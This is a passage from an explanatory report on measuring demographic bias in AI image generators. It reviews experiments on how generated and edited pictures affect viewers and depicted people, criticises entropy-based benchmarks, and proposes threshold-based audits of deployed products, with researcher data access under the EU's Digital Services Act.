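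But participants chose the pictures themselves, so the 5.5-year difference can't all be an effect of seeing them. Even in the control group, people who thought of a job as mostly female gave ages about 2.2 years lower than those who thought of it as mostly male. Searching for pictures widened this gap by 0.84 years, which is a better estimate of the pictures' effect.

### Experiments with generated pictures

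In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) tested pictures from Stable Diffusion XL and from versions they had adjusted to show more varied people. In one of four experiments, participants saw pictures of six accountants, mathematicians or tailors, either all men or half men and half women, and then estimated the percentage of men in that job in the United States. For each question, another 135 people answered without seeing any pictures.

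The all-male pictures raised the estimates and the balanced ones lowered them. The team found the same pattern when it asked how many Middle Eastern men have beards and how many Middle Eastern women cover their heads. The exception was race, where pictures of six white chefs, dietitians or journalists did not significantly change estimates of how many people in those jobs are white, although a racially mixed set lowered them. Telling participants that the pictures were AI-generated made no significant difference.

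These experiments are good evidence that generated pictures can shift an estimate made minutes later. But participants in the job experiments first had to state the apparent race and gender of every person, which most people don't do when they look at a picture. The team also treats a lower estimate as less biased, whether or not it is closer to the truth.

In *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias*, Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025) tested whether the effect extends to a more general stereotype, that men are more likely than women to be brilliant. Their three studies had 1,881 American participants. Most participants used a simulated generator, where they chose prompts from a list and saw four pictures that Stable Diffusion XL had generated for each. Twelve prompts named jobs, six stereotyped as male and six as female. The researchers controlled how many pictures matched the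 job's stereotype, then used an implicit association test to measure how strongly participants linked men with brilliance.

The table gives the results of the first study, which had about 165 people in each group. The entropy scores are calculated from the mix of pictures.

| Pictures for each job | Entropy score for each job | Implicit bias afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No jobs or people, only objects and animals | none | 0.20 |
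| All four match the stereotype | 0 | 0.18 |
| Three match, one doesn't | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Two women and two men | 1 | 0.22 |
| All four contradict the stereotype | 0 | 0.10 |

A benchmark that uses the entropy score would give the worst possible result both to the pictures that all matched the stereotype and to those that all contradicted it. Only the contradicting pictures changed viewers' implicit bias, lowering it. The balanced pictures, which would get a perfect score, made no significant difference. In this experiment, the entropy score did not predict the effect on viewers.

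The reduction may not be real, either. In the first study, bias after the contradicting pictures was 0.29 standard deviations lower than in the group that saw only objects and animals. In the second it was 0.13 lower, which was not significant, and in the third it was slightly higher. Combined, the three comparisons give a reduction of about 0.11 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.23. Sim and colleagues don't know why the third study differed, but point out that they ran it in February 2025, when news about diversity policies may have worn people out. *From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact* (2025), a study of written counter-stereotypes, describes an older experiment in which imagining a strong woman lowered implicit gender bias, but notes continuing doubts about such techniques.

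The null result for stereotyped pictures does not rule out an effect, because the interval for the group that saw only those pictures allows an increase of up to 0.16 standard deviations. Sim and colleagues suggest that a short session adds little to a stereotype people already hold. In the first study, none of the pictures changed participants' stated beliefs about gender and brilliance.

The experiments may disagree because the effect depends on how closely the question matches the pictures. People who see male accountants raise their estimate of how many accountants are men, but pictures of male physicists don't seem to make them link men more strongly with brilliance. Effects on behaviour are less clear. Sim and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vlasceanu and Amodio in which people favoured men more in hiring decisions after seeing stereotyped search results than after seeing less stereotyped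 ones.

Years of exposure could have a larger effect than a 15-minute session. Sim and colleagues found that people who used image generators more often also scored higher on explicit gender bias and sexism, but the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.21 in the second study) and don't show that the pictures caused the higher scores. Men scored higher on most of these measures in the first study, for example, so the correlation could arise because men use generators more.

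### When the model edits a photo

Image products also edit photos of real people, and a bad edit can affect the person in the photo before anyone else sees it. Saravanan, Kocielnik and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Social Bias in Downstream Applications of Text-to-Image Foundation Models*, tested this kind of editing with Stable Diffusion 2.1. The model edits a photo by adding noise and then removing it, guided by a new prompt. A setting called strength controls the amount of noise. Its default is 0.8, and at the maximum of 1.0 little of the original photo remains.

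The team used headshots of Black and white women and men, half of them real photos and half generated. It asked the model to show each person as a doctor and a chief executive, or as a dishwasher and a fast-food worker. The table shows how often the person's apparent gender changed, averaged across the study's groups.

| Strength | Women, high-paid jobs | Men, high-paid jobs | Women, low-paid jobs | Men, low-paid jobs |
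|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 11% | 8% | 4% | 21% |
| 0.8 (default) | 38% | 7% | 21% | 39% |
| 1.0 | 78% | 6% | 39% | 49% |

The paper's headline figures, 78% for women and 6% for men, were measured at the maximum strength. At the default, the model still turned more than a third of the women into men when it made them doctors or chief executives. It also lightened the average skin tone in the real photos of Black people, slightly at the default and strongly at the maximum.

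Counting the women and men in the finished pictures can miss these errors. For the low-paid jobs at the default strength, equal numbers of women and men would become 59% women and 41% men, a fairly mild skew, even though the model would have changed the apparent gender of 30% of the people. A tester has to compare each picture with the original to find these changes.

Saravanan and colleagues also used the model as a classifier. They added noise to a picture, had the model remove it once for each of two job titles, and chose the title that gave the smaller error. The pictures contained no clues about the person's job. When one job was mostly male and the other mostly female, the classifier chose the mostly male job for 64% of the generated pictures of men and 28% of those of women. Averaging over more noise samples, which usually makes such classifiers more accurate, increased the gap.

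These results are old, and newer editors may preserve a person's face much better. Their error rates need to be measured separately, because counting the doctors a model draws from scratch doesn't show whether it keeps a user's face, gender and skin tone when it edits an image.

### What people notice about pictures of their own group

Some problems are easier to find by asking the people depicted. Smith and colleagues reviewed interviews, focus groups and other user studies in which participants recognized stereotypes about gender, race, age and disability. Participants objected to who appeared, as well as to facial expressions, signs of poverty and cultural details, and called some of the portrayals disparaging. The refused request for a photo of a person with bipolar disorder came from one of these studies. Another, "I Don't See Myself Represented Here at All" (Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan,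 2024), examined Stable Diffusion's pictures of people of different nationalities and gender identities. Such studies can't estimate how often a problem occurs, but they can reveal problems that researchers hadn't thought to measure.

A product could show disabled people as often as they appear in the population and still portray them badly. OpenAI found that DALL·E 3 strongly associated blindness and deafness with certain objects that may not be representative. Park, Min and colleagues collected photos, storyboards and comics from newer models in which purple hair stood for mental illness and headphones for autism, and one storyboard about mental illness included a close-up of drinks.

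The reasons for a character's behaviour can also be demeaning. In one of the team's scenarios, either a blind person or a female nurse depends on others. The pictures showed the blind person getting practical help with everyday tasks, but showed the nurse as emotionally vulnerable or reliant on a man. The blind person's portrayal was more respectful, but counting how often each character appears would not reveal this difference.

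A group can also appear in the right numbers but with almost no variety. AlDahoul and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion XL gave nearly all Middle Eastern men beards, brown skin and traditional clothes. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between its pictures of Middle Eastern people was 0.61, the highest of the six racial groups. The average fell to 0.41 in a version trained on more varied faces. If all six groups were equally common in a set of pictures, the set would get a perfect entropy score for race with either version. But the experiment on beards suggests that the two versions would leave viewers with different beliefs about Middle Eastern men.

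### Is a biased picture harmful without an effect?

Researchers disagree about whether a skewed set of pictures is a problem in itself or only if it changes what people believe or do. Munson took the second view of search results, saying that you need to know whether they shift perceptions "before you can say whether this is a problem". This view helps a company decide which problems to fix first, since a skew in pictures that users delete matters less than one in pictures that millions see. Even when an effect is proven, people can disagree about what to do. Munson told the University of Washington (2015) that search-engine designers might reach different conclusions.

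The main problem with waiting for proof is that small effects are hard to detect. A study would need about 1,570 people in each group for an 80% chance of finding an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, roughly nine times as many as Sim and colleagues had. An effect of that size could still matter if it built up over years or reached many people.

Judging pictures only by their effects could also mean that a product should show every physicist as a woman and every nurse as a man, if the reduction that Sim and colleagues first found is real. But only 4% of participants in their third study wanted pictures that went against the stereotype, while 44% preferred the real gender split and 32% an equal one.

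The other view is that misrepresentation is wrong whatever viewers come to believe. This view is most convincing when an identifiable person or group has a complaint. A woman who asks for a professional headshot and gets a picture of a man has a reason to object, even if she deletes it immediately. So does a disabled person who makes a harmless request for a picture of someone with the same disability, if the request fails.

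The argument is weaker for a count of generated people, because whether the count misrepresents anyone depends on the target and the purpose of the pictures. In *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists*, 69% of the generated eye doctors were men, compared with 73% of real ones in the United States. Women therefore made up less than half of the generated doctors, but a slightly larger share than in the actual profession. The study concludes that whether the pictures are biased depends on how they are used, and a medical school's recruitment brochure and a report on today's workforce could reasonably use different targets.

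## How can a deployed image generator be evaluated better?

Counting the people in generated pictures doesn't measure whether users keep those pictures or how the published ones affect viewers. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) proposes three layers of testing, each taking in more of a system's surroundings. The capability layer covers the system's outputs and its technical parts, such as training data and filters. The human interaction layer covers the people who use the system or see its output. The systemic impact layer covers society, the economy and the environment.

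The table applies these layers to ChatGPT's image tool, with examples of tests that would fit each one.

| Layer | Question | Possible test | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Who appears when a prompt leaves gender open, and which requests fail? | Count people and refusals | OpenAI, or outsiders through the app and the API |
| Human interaction | Do users accept the first picture? Can disabled users get a usable picture of someone like them? | User studies, or counts of edits and repeat requests | Universities for user studies, OpenAI for its own logs |
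| Systemic impact | Has the tool changed who appears in job advertisements? | Compare advertisements from before and after employers adopted it | Governments or researchers, with help from publishers |

Weidinger and colleagues give AI developers the main responsibility for evaluating the capability layer, companies that build applications that for human interaction, and third parties such as governments that for systemic impact. OpenAI both trains the model and runs ChatGPT, so it has the best access for the first two layers. Outsiders can study systemic impact more easily, but the results are hard to interpret. If more women appear in job advertisements after employers adopt the tool, the cause could be a new recruitment policy rather than the tool.

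Few tests go beyond a system's output. Google DeepMind (2023) found that 85.6% of published evaluations of generative AI concerned capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. The capability tests were also narrow. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) reports that 23% of 95 tests for representation and toxicity measured links between occupations and two genders. It traces this pairing to tests of whether language software could work out whom a pronoun refers to. Researchers later used those tests to measure social bias in general, and the same pairing appeared in tests of image generators, including OpenAI's for DALL·E 2.

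### From a distance to a verdict

Even results from all three layers don't show whether a product is good enough. Smith and colleagues call work "target fairness" if it declares an ideal and measures the distance to it. "Threshold fairness" adds a tolerance (the largest acceptable distance) and a rule for deciding whether the product is within it. The rule should allow for measurement uncertainty. Smith and colleagues consider a target sufficient for exploring a problem or comparing models, but they expect a threshold when somebody certifies a product or claims to have made it fair. Without a threshold, a developer can present any reduction in the distance as success.

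A rule that sets a tolerance for each occupation also needs to set how many occupations must meet it. According to the survey, Naik and Nushi found that only 8 of 43 occupations came within 5% of US workforce statistics. The survey lists their study under target fairness in one place and threshold fairness in another, perhaps because a tolerance alone leaves the required number of occupations open.

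Suppose a university wants pictures of engineers for its recruitment brochures. Before testing a product, it chooses a target of 50% women and a tolerance of 10 percentage points, so anything from 40% to 60% is acceptable. It then sends 400 differently worded requests for an engineer, gets one picture from each, and counts 184 women, or 46%. The 95% confidence interval is

0.46 ± 1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 400) = 0.46 ± 0.049

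or 41.1% to 50.9%. The university passes a product if the whole interval lies inside the acceptable range and fails it if the whole interval lies outside. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

| Women | Pictures | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | 400 | 41.1–50.9% | Pass |
| 46% | 100 | 36.2–55.8% | Inconclusive |
| 30% | 400 | 25.5–34.5% | Fail |

This rule is cautious. With 400 pictures, a product that really draws 40% women would pass only about 2% of the time, but one that really draws 46% would pass only about two thirds of the time. If the rule instead passed any product whose result doesn't differ significantly from 50%, a product with 7 women in 20 pictures would pass simply because the sample was so small.

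Refusals can also change the verdict. If 20 of the 400 requests return no picture and 175 of the 380 pictures returned show women, the share is still 46%. But the missing pictures might all have shown men, or all women. Allowing for both possibilities widens the interval to 38.9–53.6%, and the result changes from a pass to inconclusive. Labelling errors would add uncertainty.

Someone has to choose the tolerance, because it can't be derived mathematically. Weidinger and colleagues argue that a threshold is legitimate only if it comes from a suitable process, such as an expert group, a democratic institution or a deliberation that includes the people affected, and that it may differ between uses. A university can reasonably choose a tolerance for its own brochures, but OpenAI has a much weaker claim to choose one for everybody who uses ChatGPT.

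### A combined test

A better test of a product would start with real requests and follow them through the system. The tester first writes down the target share of women and the tolerance, then sorts a sample of requests into types, such as occupations, portraits, everyday scenes and comics. With these four types, taking 200 requests of each works better than taking 800 at random. If occupations make up 10% of use, a random sample would contain only about 80 of them, and the margin of error for that type could be 11 points instead of 7. Weighting each type's result by how often people request that type then gives the share of women in the images people actually request.

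Next, the tester runs the same requests through three routes. The numbers here are invented and cover only requests that the chat model accepted.

| Route | Share of women |
|---|---|
| Original prompts, sent straight to the model | 20% |
| Rewritten prompts, sent to the model with no output filter | 42% |
| Full system | 38% |

In this example, rewriting raises the share of women by 22 points and the output filter lowers it by 4. For the comparison to work, the tester has to save the rewritten prompt from each run of the full system and send exactly that text to the model, because the rewriter may produce a different prompt next time. The tester also records every refusal on the first attempt and the component that caused it.

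Each record should include the date, version, mode and language. The tester should also keep the pictures in case the labelling program changes. At the next release, the tester repeats the test with some of the old requests to detect changes in the product, and adds some new ones to reflect changes in what people ask for. Comparing versions precisely may take more than 800 requests.

The developers shouldn't see all the test requests. Weidinger and colleagues warn that when developers run a test often, it becomes a target and stops being a good measure. They recommend separate tests for development and for public assurance, run by different people. An outside auditor could keep half of the requests secret and replace that half after each release.

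| Step | What an outsider can do | What needs the provider | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample requests by type | Use public or donated prompts | Draw a random sample of current requests | Privacy review, and time to sort requests |
| Run model and system | Approximate the routes through APIs | Switch components off one at a time | A few thousand pictures, and labelling |
| Log rewriting and refusals | Record refusals and any rewritten text the API returns | Record all rewritten text and the cause of each refusal | Some engineering and storage |
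| Fix dates and versions | Note the date, mode and product name | Identify every change to instructions and filters | Very little |
| Track what users do | Run surveys and experiments | Count downloads, edits and repeat requests | Payments to participants, or privacy review |
| Repeat | Test whatever is on sale | Test before release, and test retired versions | Most of the running costs again |

With 800 requests and three routes, each release needs 2,400 pictures, which would cost $120 at an assumed 5 cents each. If two people label every picture and spend 10 seconds on each, they need about 13 hours between them. Obtaining the requests is probably the hardest part.

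Outsiders can replay only the text of a request, while a provider can include the earlier conversation and stored details about the user, which may determine who appears in the picture. If the tester also ran a standard benchmark on the same versions, the results from several products would allow benchmark scores to be compared with results on real requests, a comparison that is currently missing.

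### Who can get real requests?

The provider has the best data for evaluating its image generator and the most direct access to it. OpenAI's study of 1.1 million ChatGPT prompts showed that a company can measure bias on real requests while its researchers see only combined results. But a company also decides what to publish, and OpenAI has not published figures on gender or race with its 2026 image models.

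Users could donate their requests to researchers. ChatGPT lets them export their chat history, so researchers wouldn't need OpenAI's permission. But volunteers may differ from other users, and they may remove embarrassing requests before sharing. If 500 donors each gave 20 requests, the study would have 10,000 requests but reflect the habits of only 500 people. The exported chats also wouldn't show what happened inside the filters.

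In Europe, researchers may soon have a legal route. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hajdari (2026) reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, making it the first AI chatbot with that designation. The new duties start in January 2027, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*.

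Article 40 of the DSA lets researchers request public and private data. Public data is available to researchers who meet basic conditions, including those at non-profit organisations. Private data, such as logs of image requests, is available only to vetted researchers, who must belong to a research institution and publish their results free of charge. The project must help people understand risks to society in the EU, or assess what the company does about them. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) list negative effects on non-discrimination among these risks, so a study of gender bias in generated images could qualify.

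It is less certain that the law covers ChatGPT's image tool. The designation rests on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. Researchers would have to extend that argument to images, and their case would be stronger when the thinking mode searches the web than when a request involves no search.

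The procedure is also slow. National regulators have 80 working days, or 16 weeks, to decide whether to send a request to the company. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. On 19 February 2026 the team received a rejection on five of seven points, even though two members had taken part in a pilot project on data access. OpenAI may have replaced a version by the time a researcher receives data on it, so it would be safer to request records that cover several versions.

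Regulators had received 49 applications for private data by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In September, the researcher Katrin Weller told a conference that regulators had not approved any, according to Bruns's notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). Twelve days earlier, Vermeulen and Lemoine had written that the organisation AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google's AI search summaries. The two accounts conflict, unless AlgorithmWatch had applied but was still waiting. Either way, few researchers have benefited so far.

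Researchers must apply separately for each platform's data, and they can't use the EU's Digital Services Act to get data from a service that the European Commission hasn't designated. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models and to appoint independent experts to do so, but it gives universities no similar right to usage data.

The DSA also requires designated services to pay for a yearly independent audit, and companies publish the audit reports along with their own risk assessments (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). These audits examine whether a company meets its legal duties, which doesn't necessarily involve counting the people in its pictures. The most practical arrangement for the combined test would be for OpenAI to run it and for an auditor to choose the sample, hold the secret requests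 and check the published results.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Image requests can contain names, health details and photos of other people, and users didn't write them for researchers. To protect privacy, researchers could analyse the requests in a secure environment run by the company or a third party, without receiving a copy. They could then publish totals and leave out rare types of request that might identify someone. This works less well for uploaded photos, because the people in them may not know that someone shared their picture. Researchers could test photo editing with paid volunteers instead.

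To compare how well a product works for different groups of users, the tester also needs to know who belongs to each group. Weidinger and colleagues point out that measuring sensitive traits can put communities at risk. Counting the people in generated pictures avoids this risk because they are invented, which is a good reason to do it first.

Companies also have commercial objections, since a rewriter's instructions may be valuable and details about a filter could help people evade it. But the combined test doesn't require anyone to publish the instructions or the prompts that get past the filter. The public only needs to know how often the rewriter adds a woman and how many pictures of women the filter blocks. Under the DSA, commercial interests don't automatically justify refusing access, though they can justify stricter security. Platforms have also argued that researchers can't be trusted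 with sensitive data. In her talk, Weller replied that the same platforms regularly sell such data.

### What standard benchmarks are still good for

Rerunning a fixed set of prompts on each new version of a product takes little effort and works as a regression test. If the share of women in the product's images of engineers falls from 30% to 10%, its developers should investigate before releasing the new version, even if few users ask for engineers. The test can detect such changes, but it does not measure how much bias users see.

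Benchmarks also work well for choosing between downloadable models. A developer might use one to discard the most skewed models and then test the rest on requests from the intended product. Rauh and colleagues argue that a well-founded threshold is hard to set without knowing the context of use, so the model with the best score may still not be acceptable.

Finally, benchmarks can find failures that deserve a closer look. After finding that Qwen-Image often failed to follow requests that contradicted a stereotype, Dai and colleagues ran further checks, which gave much better evidence of a real problem than one surprising score. In scenes with the strongest stereotyped default, the gap in success between requests that matched the stereotype and requests that contradicted it was still 45.7 points with new seeds. Stable Diffusion 3 had no gap in scenes where its default was weakest, but a gap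 of 58.6 points where its default was strongest.

In the same study, Dai and colleagues warn that a low rate of stereotypes for disability, nationality, sexual orientation and socioeconomic status doesn't mean that the model avoids stereotypes. When asked to draw the two contrasting attributes in these categories, the model rarely made both recognizable. In more than 70% of the pictures from open prompts, the judges saw neither attribute. Dai and colleagues kept the 151 scenes as diagnostic cases.
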